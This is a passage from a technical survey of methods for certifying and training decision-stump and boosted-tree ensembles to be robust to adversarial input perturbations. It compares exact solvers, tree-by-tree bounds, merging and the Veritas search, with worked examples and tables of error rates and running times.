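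Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(Pd + T). A more conservative count is P(d + T), because filling in an entry may require comparing several thresholds on the same feature. Either way, the time is polynomial once the user fixes the number of steps.

On the 20-stump model that separates 2s from 6s, with an l1 radius of 0.3, the program could not certify 9.69% of the test images, while the exact integer program found an error rate of 9.64%, a difference of one image out of 1,990. The program took 1.2 milliseconds per image, and the integer program took about 82 times as long. On four other datasets, the two methods agreed or differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

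This is good evidence that rounding loses little on small ensembles. However, the test was not very demanding, because an l1 ball of radius 0.3 lies inside the l∞ ball of the same radius, for which Wang and colleagues had trained this model.

They also trained with the rounded program in place of the exact worst margin. The loss stays convex in the two leaf values. They had to start with a small ε and increase it as they added stumps, because otherwise the first few stumps used up too much of the budget. With 40 stumps and an l1 radius of 1, the l1 robust test error on the 2s and 6s was 99.5% with normal training, 44.2% with training for l∞, and 33.5% with training for l1. The ordinary test errors were 2.8%, 3.9% and 7.7%, respectively.

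### Certifying a smoothed ensemble

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, get l1 and l2 guarantees by changing the model. Their smoothed model adds random noise to the input and predicts the class that the stumps would output most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the stumps output the predicted class with probability p above one half, no l2 change smaller than

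σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is about 0.64.

For most models, estimating p takes around 100,000 noisy copies of each input and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. For stumps, p can be calculated exactly because the noise is independent for each feature, so the outputs of g₁, g₂ and so on are independent too. A dynamic program combines their distributions one feature at a time. To keep its table small, Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values, typically to 100 levels. Certifying about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s for an ensemble of more than 500 stumps took about 1.2 seconds in total.

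The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model with rounded leaf values, so a user has to deploy that model to get it. The radius is a lower bound on r*, even though p is exact, because two models with the same p can have different minimal adversarial perturbations.

### Several classes: verification stays exact, training does not

With more than two classes, each class has its own sum of stumps, and the model predicts the class with the largest sum. To check whether an l∞ perturbation can raise a rival class c above the true class y, Andriushchenko and Hein use the usual algorithm to find the exact minimum of F_y − F_c, which is an ensemble of 2T stumps. As in VeriGB, each rival class needs its own check.

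Training is harder. The one-vs-all approach trains a separate ensemble for each class to distinguish it from all the others. Without an attacker, the total loss is a sum of independent losses, and each ensemble can train alone. An attacker, though, has to use the same changed input against all of them. The robust loss is

max over δ of [L(y₁F₁(x + δ)) + … + L(y_K F_K(x + δ))],

where y_c is +1 for the true class and −1 for the rest.

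With two classes, the loss depends on one margin, so the smallest margin gives the largest loss. With K classes there are K margins, and a change that lowers one may raise another. The sum of their losses does not split into a separate problem for each feature. Andriushchenko and Hein say it is not clear how to minimise this loss exactly. They instead allow a different worst change for each class, which gives an upper bound and lets the ensembles be trained separately again.

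### Can training avoid the quadratic cost?

*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) reduces the dependence on the number of examples, n, from n² to n log n. For 12,000 examples, n² is 144 million and n log n is about 163,000.

Replacing the exponential loss with a count of errors makes thresholds faster to compare. An example counts as one error if its perturbation ball reaches any leaf with the wrong class. For a given threshold, the two new leaves have only four possible pairs of classes, and six running totals are enough to compare them. Moving to the next threshold in sorted order changes these totals by one example, so the update takes constant time. A convex loss would require another pass through all n examples.

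The count is exact for a single tree. For a boosted ensemble, Guo and colleagues multiply the worst exponential losses of the separate trees, which amounts to the tree-by-tree bound. Their method is therefore a faster alternative to training on that bound, but it does not speed up exact training.

In tests on 18 datasets, their boosted trees trained about ten times faster than those of Andriushchenko and Hein. They were significantly more robust on nine datasets, about equal on seven and worse on two. Three of the nine wins appear to be on image datasets with 3,072 features, on which the older method did not finish within 12 hours. The comparison used deeper trees, so it doesn't show how much time the newer method would save on stumps.

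Robust boosting was also slow in independent timings. Gerlach and colleagues trained Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps on six datasets with at most 10,000 examples each, which took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes. A random forest with a fast robust splitting rule, called Groot, took between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds and was about as robust on most of the datasets.

### What stumps cannot learn

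A sum of one-feature functions cannot represent an interaction between features. Suppose the correct label is +1 when exactly one of two yes/no features is "yes", and −1 otherwise. To classify every case correctly, g₁(no) + g₂(no) and g₁(yes) + g₂(yes) must be negative, and g₁(no) + g₂(yes) and g₁(yes) + g₂(no) must be positive. But both pairs of sums add up to the same total, which can't be both negative and positive. So no ensemble of stumps can represent this rule, although a single tree of depth two can.

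Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees of depth 4 had a lower robust test error than exactly trained stumps on seven of the eight datasets, even though the trees' training minimised only a bound. The exception was diabetes, where the robust test error was 35.7% for the trees and 31.8% for the stumps, and the chosen stump model consisted of a single stump. On the digits 2 and 6, the trees had a test error of 0.7% and a robust test error of 3.8%, compared with 3.0% and 9.2% for the stumps. On cod-rna, the test error was 6.9% for the trees and 11.2% for the stumps, but the robust test errors were close, at 21.3% and 22.6%.

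The loss of accuracy can be much smaller on tabular data. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests, the robust stumps were at least as accurate as an ordinary random forest on five of the six datasets, after rounding, and three percentage points less accurate on the sixth. On the fraud data, both models were just under 80% accurate on unchanged inputs. Under attack, the forest's accuracy fell to 10%, while the stumps' stayed at 78%.

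## How tight is the tree-by-tree bound for boosted trees?

Grouping stumps by feature gives the exact worst margin, but the method fails when a tree tests more than one feature. For deeper boosted trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree bound, which is a lower bound on the worst margin. It takes seconds to compute, while integer programming can take days. The bound is nearly exact on trees trained to do well on it, but on other trees it can fail to prove that many robust inputs are robust.

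### Each tree picks its own worst leaf

The minimum of a sum is never smaller than the sum of the separate minima. For an ensemble this means

G(x, y) = min Σ_t y·f_t(x′) ≥ Σ_t min y·f_t(x′) = G̃(x, y),

where every minimum is over the points x′ in the perturbation ball. On the left, all the trees have to use the same x′. On the right, each tree can use a different one.

Each term on the right is a single-tree problem. Under the l∞ norm, the algorithm walks down from the root, follows both branches wherever the ball has points on both sides of a threshold, and keeps the smallest value of y·f_t among the leaves it reaches. This takes O(Tl) time for T trees with l leaves each. An ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, but the algorithm visits at most 800 leaves to compute the bound.

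A positive G̃ proves that the input is robust, while a G̃ of zero or less leaves the question open.

In the three-stump example, the bound fails as soon as the ball reaches the −1 leaves of both A and B.

| ε | Tree-by-tree bound | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 0.1 and below 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 or more | −2.5 | −0.5 |

For ε between 0.1 and 0.4, the bound is 2 too low because A and B require incompatible values of x1. The certified radius is 0.1, a quarter of the true radius r* = 0.4. At ε = 0.2, the bound gives an exponential loss of 4.48, while the true robust loss is 0.61.

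The bound is loose when no single input in the ball reaches the worst leaf of every tree. It is exact for a hundred copies of the same tree, because one input is worst for all of them. It is also exact if the ball reaches more than one leaf in at most one tree, since the output of every other tree is then constant over the ball. Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles whose thresholds are far enough apart to make the bound exact for every input under l∞.

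The inequality holds for every norm, but l1 and l2 add another source of slack because the bound applies the whole perturbation budget to each tree separately. In the earlier example with the leaves "x1 ≥ 0.7" and "x2 ≥ 0.7", an l1 ball of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.5) contains points in either leaf but none in both. Suppose the label is +1 and each stump gives −0.5 in that leaf and +1 in its other leaf. The worst margin is then 0.5, but the tree-by-tree bound adds −0.5 for each stump and gives −1. The bound is loose here even though the stumps use different features.

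### With several classes, the bound compares two extremes

With several classes, as for stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein apply the bound to F_y − F_c, where y is the true class, for each other class c.

The result is the lowest score the trees could give the true class minus the highest score they could give the rival, with the worst-case leaf again chosen separately for each tree. Suppose the true class's score has a lower bound of 0.2 and the rival's score has an upper bound of 0.5. The bound on the difference is then −0.3, which doesn't show that the true class beats the rival. But the true class could still win everywhere in the ball if the two scores rise and fall together.

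The calculation still takes little compute. Each tree's lowest or highest reachable leaf is the same for every rival class, so a ten-class model with 37 trees per class needs only 370 tree traversals per image.

### Training a tree on its worst case

When boosting adds a new tree f, the tree-by-tree bound limits the robust loss on example i to

L(G̃(xᵢ, yᵢ) + min yᵢ·f(x′)).

The algorithm computes the first term once, before it fits the new tree. With the exponential loss, this term gives the training example a weight of exp(−G̃). In the three-stump example at ε = 0.2, that weight is 4.48, while ordinary boosting would use exp(−2.5), or about 0.08. Robust boosting would therefore focus much more on fitting this input, even though it is already robust.

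The algorithm builds the new tree by greedy splitting, as ordinary tree learners do. For each feature and threshold, it assigns an example to a leaf as follows:

- If the example's whole interval is below the threshold, it goes to the left leaf.
- If the whole interval is at or above the threshold, it goes to the right leaf.
- If the interval contains points on both sides, the example counts in whichever leaf is worse for its label.

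The third case depends only on which leaf has the higher value. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore solve the problem twice, once with the right leaf's value at least as high as the left's and once with it lower, and keep the better result. Each problem is convex in the two leaf values. Unless one of the limits applies, the best value for a leaf is again ½ ln(P/N), where P and N now cover only the examples that count in that leaf.

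A dataset of six examples with one feature, with ε = 0.1, illustrates how this affects the thresholds. The examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 have label −1, and those at 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9 have label +1. This is the first tree, so all the weights are 1 and the total loss starts at 6.

An ordinary stump would split at 0.5 and classify everything correctly. With leaf values of −1 and +1, the largest that Andriushchenko and Hein's cap allows, its ordinary loss is 2.21. But an attacker can push the examples at 0.45 and 0.55 across the threshold, so its robust loss is 6.91, which is higher than with no stump at all. Changing the leaf values to about −0.35 and +0.35 at the same threshold lowers the robust loss to 5.66.

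Moving the threshold helps more. Anywhere between 0.55 and 0.7, the right leaf is safe for the examples at 0.8 and 0.9 and can take the value +1. The left leaf gets about −0.55. The robust loss falls to 4.20. This stump misclassifies the example at 0.55, but no attacker can change its predictions for the other five. (A threshold between 0.3 and 0.45 does equally well by giving up the example at 0.45 instead.)

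### Why the new tree needs pruning

In a deeper tree, an example near a threshold goes down both branches, and later splits in either branch can affect it. This is a problem for greedy splitting, which evaluates each split only by the leaves it creates.

Suppose an example can reach two branches, and its worst value is −0.2 in the first and −0.5 in the second. A split that raises the first value to +0.3 improves that branch but leaves the example's worst value in the whole tree at −0.5. If the same split harms other examples, the total loss can go up.

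Andriushchenko and Hein deal with this by pruning each tree after building it. They work upwards from the leaves and remove splits according to the bound on the whole tree's loss. In the extreme case only the root split remains, and it is guaranteed to lower the bound, so each new tree reduces the bound on the training loss. This also holds when boosting adds only a fraction of each new tree, a common way to reduce overfitting, because the loss is convex in the leaf values.

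This guarantee covers only the training data. The number of trees to keep was chosen by computing the bound on a validation set, 20% of the original training data, and taking the number with the lowest error.

Guo and colleagues avoid part of the problem when choosing splits. Their method records whether an example can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere in the tree. If it can, the example counts as an error under any new split, so it doesn't affect which split is chosen. Single trees grown this way had an average robust test error of 22.0% over 18 datasets, compared with 25.0% for trees grown by Andriushchenko and Hein's rule, and were significantly more robust on 16 of the datasets. Guo and colleagues suggest that the older rule did worse because it considers only the node being split.

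### How much robustness does the bound miss?

Andriushchenko and Hein computed the bound and the exact robust test error for boosted trees of depth 4, using the feasibility version of the integer program for the exact values. The table gives both in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Normal: exact | Normal: bound | Trained on bound: exact | Trained on bound: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
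| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 41.6 | 47.1 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Signs: 100 km/h and roadworks | 8/255 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Signs: 30 and 70 km/h | 8/255 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

The paper's main table gives the exact error for the normal cod-rna model as 37.6%, but this is probably a copying mistake. The appendix lists 37.6% as the error found by an attack and 41.6% as the exact error, and for the other seven datasets the main table matches the appendix's exact column. The gap to the bound is therefore probably 5.5 percentage points rather than 9.5.

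The gap is widest for the normal model of digits 2 and 6. About 200 of the 1,990 test images (10%) are robust, but the bound proves none of them robust. For the model trained on the bound, it proves all but about six of the robust images.

Normal training doesn't always produce a loose bound. On the roadworks signs, the gap for the normally trained model is only 0.1 points. The small gap for sandals and sneakers is weaker evidence, because almost every image is vulnerable, which leaves little robustness for the bound to miss.

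The number of trees does not explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the ranges were similar: 18 to 150 trees for the normal models and 9 to 148 for the models trained on the bound. But it may explain why the bound was also fairly tight for models trained on attacked examples, where the largest gap was 0.8 points. Six of those eight models had 12 trees or fewer, including the diabetes model, which had one tree and for which the bound is therefore exact by definition.

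### Seconds instead of days

The next table compares running times on whole test sets for models trained on the bound. The ten-digit and ten-garment models have trees up to 30 levels deep, and the other models have trees of depth 4.

| Model | Test inputs | Bound on error | Exact error | Time for bound | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 137 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 12 ms | 5.8 s |
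| cod-rna | 271,617 | 21.4% | 21.3% | 3.5 s | 31.9 min |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,990 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 0.10 s | 2.6 min |
| Ten digits | 10,000 | 15.8% | 12.5% | 4.6 s | 5.5 days |
| Ten types of garment | 10,000 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 4.2 s | 3.3 days |

On the ten digits, the bound was roughly 100,000 times faster but left about 330 robust images unproved. (The paper reports a speed-up of 135,893, which does not match its rounded times.) Two factors could explain the looser result. The bound chooses a leaf separately in each of the 74 trees used to compare two digits, and the trees are much deeper than in the two-class models. The experiments don't show how much each factor contributes.

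A user who needs the exact error can run the bound first and then run the solver only on the remaining images. On the ten digits, the bound proves 84.2% of the images robust and the model misclassifies 2.7%, which leaves about 1,310. At the average of 48 seconds per image, the solver would take about 17 hours on these, instead of 5.5 days on all the images. The real saving is probably smaller, since the remaining images are likely to be harder than average.

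An attack can further reduce the remaining work, because any input it breaks needs no further check. Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack repeatedly picks about half of the features at random, moves each to an edge of its allowed interval, and keeps the change if the margin falls. For three of the eight depth-4 models trained on the bound, the attack's lower bound on the error equals the tree-by-tree upper bound to one decimal place, so the error is known without the integer program. For the normal model of digits 1 and 5, the attack found an error of 59.1% and the bound gave 96.0%. The exact error is 90.7%, so neither method is close enough to replace the solver.

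### A solver result in the upper-bound column

Andriushchenko and Hein also compare their trees with convolutional neural networks in a table that gives lower and upper bounds on the robust test error. For the trees that classify all ten digits, the table lists 12.46% for both bounds.

This entry is the exact error from the integer program. It is a valid upper bound, but a reader could easily mistake it for the fast bound, which is 15.8%. The same applies to the garments, where the table gives 23.17% and the fast bound is 25.9%.

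Using the fast bound would not change the ranking on either dataset. On the digits, the best neural network had an upper bound of 8.05% and the other two had 19.32% and 26.92%, so the trees would still come second. But the ranking uses proven upper bounds, and the networks' true errors may be lower. The network with the 19.32% bound had a lower bound of 7.95%, so it may have been more robust than the trees.

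### Why training on the bound makes it tight

As with stumps, training on the bound discourages trees whose worst leaves cannot all be reached by the same input, because the loss counts those leaves anyway. Ordinary training does not penalize such conflicts.

The choice of thresholds also affects how tight the bound is. In the six-example stump above, the ball around each correctly classified example reaches only one leaf. If this happens in nearly every tree, few trees have more than one reachable leaf, so there is little room for the bound to be loose.

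The digit models show the same pattern. More than 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits are fully black or white, with values of 0 or 1. At ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0 can rise to 0.3 and a pixel at 1 can fall to 0.7, so neither can cross a threshold between those values. Andriushchenko and Hein found that the robust model for digits 2 and 6, which was trained on the bound, has almost all its thresholds in this range. The normal model has most of its thresholds close to 0 or 1, where an attacker can easily cross them. Only grey pixels can change which leaf a tree reaches in the robust model, while almost any pixel can in the normal model.

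This explanation fits the results, but Andriushchenko and Hein did not count the leaves each ball reaches, so it is hard to say how much of the tightness comes from the thresholds and how much from the leaf values.

Training on the bound could also have a drawback, because the bound does not count robustness that comes from conflicts between the attacks on different trees, as in the three stumps. For stumps this drawback was small. For deeper trees its size is unknown, because there is no efficient exact training to compare with.

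### The bound can rank models in the wrong order

A bound's tightness on models trained for it is a poor guide to its tightness on other models, such as the normally trained models of digits 1 and 5. The errors are again in percent, at ε = 0.3.

| Depth | Trees | Exact error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 88.5 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 72 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

By exact error, the model of depth 2 is the most robust and the model of depth 8 is the least, but the bound reverses this order. Someone who used the bound to choose between these models would therefore pick the least robust one, though none of them would be useful against an attacker at this ε.

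There is no simple correction for depth or size. As the trees get deeper and fewer, the gap shrinks from 10.5 points to 1.9 in the digit models but grows in the normal cod-rna models, from 2.2 points with 298 trees of depth 2 to 12.3 points with 72 trees of depth 8.

When tuning models for robustness, Gerlach and colleagues verified every candidate exactly, and they suggest approximate verification to reduce the computation. A bound seems reasonably safe for comparing models that were all trained using it. If the candidates include ordinary forests or boosted trees, as theirs did, a bound may favour a model because it is easy to verify rather than because it is robust. Merging small groups of trees makes the bound tighter but takes more computation.

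### Is a bound a good training target?

Older methods either trained on attacked examples, which gives no upper bound on the robust loss, or used a fast approximation of the worst case by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which was not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

In Andriushchenko and Hein's tests with trees of depth 4, training on the tree-by-tree bound gave the lowest exact robust test error on all eight datasets. On digits 2 and 6, the error was 15.1% with attacked examples, 6.9% with the approximation and 3.8% with the bound. On breast cancer, the errors were 27.0%, 13.1% and 6.6%.

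The difference on the ten digits looks larger still, at 31.2% for the approximation and 12.5% for the bound. Part of that difference may come from depth, because the trees trained on the approximation had depth 8 and the others had up to 30 levels.

The more robust models are often somewhat less accurate on unchanged inputs. Compared with normal training, the test error rose from 3.4% to 6.9% on cod-rna and from 22.7% to 27.3% on diabetes. On digits 2 and 6, it rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

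Gerlach and colleagues later found similar weaknesses in the approximation. On fraud data, boosted trees trained with it had 41% accuracy under attack, compared with 78% for Andriushchenko and Hein's robust stumps. Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why the approximation helped so little. The models had different depths, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training target than the direct one at depth 4.

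### What has improved since 2019?

The error rates above are from 2019. In 2020, Wang and colleagues described the method as the only tree-ensemble defence with provable guarantees. Later work has made this kind of training faster and extended it to other norms, but it is less clear from that work how much further the l∞ error can fall.

The closest successor is the faster boosting method of Guo and colleagues, which trains on the same bound. Each of its trees votes for a class with a weight α. The method multiplies an example's training weight by e^α if the example's ball reaches a wrong leaf, and by e^−α otherwise. Guo and colleagues prove that the robust error on the training data falls exponentially with the number of trees if each tree does better than random guessing by some fixed amount under attack.

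The gain in robustness over the 2019 method was mostly modest where both methods finished.

| Dataset | 2019 method: robust test error | 2022 method: robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 13.2% | 11.7% |
| Diabetes | 37.2% | 33.7% |
| Bank | 38.1% | 33.2% |
| Sneakers and ankle boots | 12.2% | 13.1% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2019 results. Guo and colleagues scaled the features to the range −1 to 1, so their ε of 0.4 for digits corresponds to 0.2 on the older scale, where Andriushchenko and Hein used 0.3. They also limited the older method's trees to depth 8 because of its running time but did not limit the depth of their own, so the table does not isolate the effect of the new training rule.

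Also in 2022, Horváth and colleagues reported certified accuracies up to four times higher than those of earlier tree-based methods. Their results are for smoothed stumps under the l1 and l2 norms, so they don't replace the l∞ results for deeper trees.

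## Can a cheap bound be tightened step by step?

The tree-by-tree bound is loose when it combines outputs from different trees that no single input could produce, but checking all the trees against one another takes exponential time. A compromise is to check a few at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues merge the trees in small groups, then merge the groups, and can stop after any round with a valid lower bound on the worst margin. Veritas, a later program, builds combinations one leaf at a time, always extending the one that could lower the margin most. Both methods are sound and would reach the exact answer with unlimited time and memory.

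### Merging a few trees at a time

The merging algorithm has two settings, the number of trees per group and the number of rounds, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call levels. It starts with the leaves that the perturbation ball can reach.

1. It divides the trees into groups, in the order in which the ensemble stores them.
2. In each group, it lists every combination of one leaf per tree whose boxes overlap. (These are small cliques in the leaf graph described earlier.)
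3. It replaces the group with one merged tree, which has a leaf for each combination. The new leaf's box is the overlap of the old boxes, and its value is the sum of the old values.
4. It repeats these steps on the merged trees until it has completed the chosen number of levels. Then it adds up the lowest leaf value of each remaining tree.

In the three-stump example at ε = 0.2, merging A and B gives a tree with three leaves.

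| Leaf of A | Leaf of B | x1 inside the ball | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.3 to below 0.4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 to below 0.6 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 |

The fourth combination, −1 with −1, has an empty box, so it is excluded. The lowest merged value is 0 and stump C adds 0.5, so the bound is 0.5. This is the exact worst margin, whereas the tree-by-tree bound was −1.5. Merging raises the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.4, which equals r*.

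Merging B and C instead would not improve the bound. They test different features, so every reachable leaf of B overlaps every reachable leaf of C. Their lowest merged value is −0.5, and adding A's −1 gives −1.5 again. The algorithm groups trees by position, not by whether their leaves conflict, so it can do a lot of work without improving the bound.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also describe a refinement for the final step. It goes through the remaining trees in order and finds the lowest total of any chain of leaves, one per tree, in which each leaf overlaps the one before it. On the unmerged stumps, this gives 0.5 in the order A, B, C but −1.5 in the order A, C, B, because A and B are then no longer adjacent and the method doesn't check whether their leaves overlap.

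### Why the last levels are out of reach

Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees, the ball reaches eight leaves in each, and the algorithm merges the trees in pairs. Each level of merging can square the number of leaves per tree.

| Level | Original trees in each merged tree | Maximum leaves per merged tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

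The actual numbers are lower, often much lower, because some leaves don't overlap. But the exact answer needs seven levels here, and the last level lists every possible combination of leaves from the whole ensemble.

The user sets the number of levels in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used groups of two to four trees in their tests on robustly trained models and stopped after one to three levels. If the bound is positive at some level, the input is robust and further levels are unnecessary. To find a certified radius, they repeat the calculation in a ten-step binary search over ε.

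### How much of the exact radius does merging prove?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared merging with the exact integer program on nine datasets. The table gives average l∞ radii and times per input for seven of the normally trained models. The merging times include all ten steps of the binary search.

| Model | Trees | Exact radius | Merging radius | Share of exact | Exact time | Merging time |
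|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 99% | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 86% | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 66% | 47 s | 0.40 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 81% | 23 s | 0.59 s |
| Forest cover type | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 79% | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| All ten digits | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 100% | 367 s | 5.1 s |
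| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 79% | 68 min | 1.29 s |

On HIGGS, merging was about 3,000 times faster than the exact program and proved 79% of the radius.

Some of these percentages are less precise than they look. The exact program was so slow on the last three models that its averages cover only 50 inputs, while the merging averages cover 500. The 79% for HIGGS is therefore a ratio of averages over two different sets of inputs. The 100% for the ten digits also depends on rounding, since both radii are given as 0.011. The web spam result, the weakest in the table, is more reliable because both averages cover 500 inputs.

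Robust training did not always tighten the bound. The share rose from 81% to 98% on the digits 2 and 6 and from 86% to 97% on diabetes, but it fell from 79% to 70% on forest cover type. These models came from the older training method, which approximates the worst case and does not directly penalise trees whose worst leaves are incompatible.

For a robustly trained model that classifies all ten digits, merging proved that 78% of the test images are classified correctly throughout a ball of radius 0.2 around each image. Merging took 12.6 seconds per image, while the exact program took about ten minutes.

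The chain refinement had mixed results. On the normally trained HIGGS model, it raised the proved share from 79% to 82% but increased the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds. On the robust ten-digit model, one level of merging with the refinement reached about 100% in 7.7 seconds, while two levels without it reached 96% in 12.6 seconds, so adding a level of merging is not always the best use of extra time.

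Merging works for any box, not only an l∞ ball. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this to find how far each pixel of a digit image can change without affecting the prediction when all the other pixels are fixed.

### Other norms need a distance check

Under the l1 and l2 norms, the ball can reach each of several overlapping leaves without reaching their overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore add a check to the merging algorithm. After computing the overlap of a group of leaves, they measure its distance from the input in the chosen norm and delete the group if that distance exceeds ε. The check takes time proportional to the number of features.

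For the two stumps with thresholds at 0.7 discussed earlier, the tree-by-tree bound at l1 radius 0.3 was −1. When the algorithm merges the stumps, it deletes the combination of their −0.5 leaves, because the region where those leaves overlap is at l1 distance 0.4, outside the radius. The lowest remaining value is 0.5, which is the exact worst margin.

The check applies only within a group, and each group still gets the full perturbation budget. Under l∞ this causes no error if the groups use different features, because moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move. Under l1 it can cause an error even then. The two stumps above share no features, but the bound is off by 1.5 unless they are in the same group.

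Wang and colleagues tested the l1 version on five ensembles of 20 trees. On four of them, the bound on the robust test error matched the exact error. On the fifth, for the digits 2 and 6, the bound was 8.8% and the exact error was 8.6%. Merging was 2 to 8 times faster than the exact program.

This was an easy test. With groups of three and two levels, each merged tree covers up to nine of the 20 original trees, so only three trees remain and the bound can miss few conflicts. Wang and colleagues had also trained the models for l∞ robustness, and the exact program took less than a tenth of a second per input. The tightness of the l1 bound for hundreds of trees is hard to predict from these results.

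Wang and colleagues go back to the tree-by-tree bound to train trees for these norms, because verifying the earlier trees more precisely would take too long. They track each example's remaining budget as it moves down a tree. For example, an input with a budget of 0.3 that crosses a threshold 0.2 away has 0.1 left in the l1 norm and about 0.22 in the l2 norm. They allow each path to test a feature only once.

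### Veritas adds one leaf at a time

Devos, Meert and Davis, who also developed the SMT method that splits the input space in two, introduced Veritas in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. They object to merging for three reasons.

Merging tightens the bound in only a few steps, each needing much more time and memory than the last. On ten inputs from the forest cover data, it took an average of 0.43 seconds with two levels and 11 seconds with three, and with four it ran out of memory at 8 GiB. Someone with five seconds per input would therefore have to stop at two levels and leave most of that time unused. Merging also lists combinations whether or not they could affect the bound, so much of its work is wasted. It can't produce an adversarial example unless it completes the last level.

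Veritas instead uses A*, a standard search method that always continues from the most promising partial solution. A partial solution here is a choice of leaves for the first few trees, with boxes that overlap. Its score has two parts:

- the sum of the chosen leaf values
- for each remaining tree, the lowest value among the leaves that overlap all the chosen ones

The second part is optimistic for the attacker, because the remaining trees must be consistent with the choices so far but don't have to be consistent with one another. The score is therefore never higher than the margin of any complete combination that extends the partial one.

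At each step, Veritas takes the partial combination with the lowest score and extends it with every compatible leaf of the next tree. For the three stumps at ε = 0.2, the search goes as follows.

| Combination | Chosen leaves | Estimate for the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing chosen | 0 | −1 − 1 + 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A = −1 | −1 | +1 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = +1 | +1 | −1 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = −1, B = +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
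| A = −1, B = +1, C = +0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

The search starts from the tree-by-tree bound. Choosing a leaf for A determines which leaves of B are possible, and this alone raises the bound to its exact value. The search then completes one combination, with a margin of 0.5. No other combination can have a lower margin, so the search can stop without extending A = +1.

### Bounds from both sides at any time

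If the user stops Veritas early, the lowest score among the unfinished combinations is a lower bound on the worst margin. The margin of a complete combination is an upper bound, because its box contains inputs with that margin.

The ordinary search may take a long time to complete a combination because it often returns to shorter ones with slightly better scores. Veritas therefore also uses a version that gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours combinations with more leaves already chosen. Each time this version completes a combination, it can increase the weight and continue from the same list.

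An upper bound below zero on the worst margin comes with an adversarial example. If the worst margin could still be positive or negative, the user can continue the search or leave the input undecided.

Veritas still has a worst-case running time exponential in the number of trees, as merging does. But it can reach a combination of ten leaves after building only nine shorter ones, whereas merging has to list all the combinations at every earlier level. Each step of Veritas takes more computation, though, because it has to check which leaves of the remaining trees are still compatible.

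### How much better is the search?

Devos, Meert and Davis compared the two methods on seven datasets. They trained new models with the same numbers and depths of trees as Chen, Zhang and colleagues used. The table gives the average share of the exact radius that each method proved, and the average time per input.

| Model | Merging: share | Veritas: share | Exact time | Merging time | Veritas time |
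|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 57% | 99% | 37 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| HIGGS | 46% | 88% | 44 min | 2.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Web spam | 69% | 95% | 36 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| ijcnn1 (22 features) | 90% | 99.5% | 9.3 s | 2.8 s | 0.3 s |
| All ten digits | 84% | 86% | 30 s | 4.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Ten types of garment | 87% | 91% | 85 s | 0.25 s | 6.5 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 92% | 95% | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 1.6 s |

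Veritas proved a larger radius than merging on every dataset. The gain was large on the first three datasets but only two to four percentage points on the image data. On the garment images, merging proved nearly as much in about a twenty-fifth of the time, so it may be the better choice there. Veritas's running time was more predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds on the forest cover data, compared with 32 seconds for merging. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory.

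Merging did worse here than in the original tests on some datasets. Its share fell from 79% to 46% on HIGGS, from 79% to 57% on forest cover type, and from 100% to 84% on the ten digits. For all three, the original exact averages covered only 50 inputs, so the earlier shares may have been too high. The new models and different merging settings could also explain the change.

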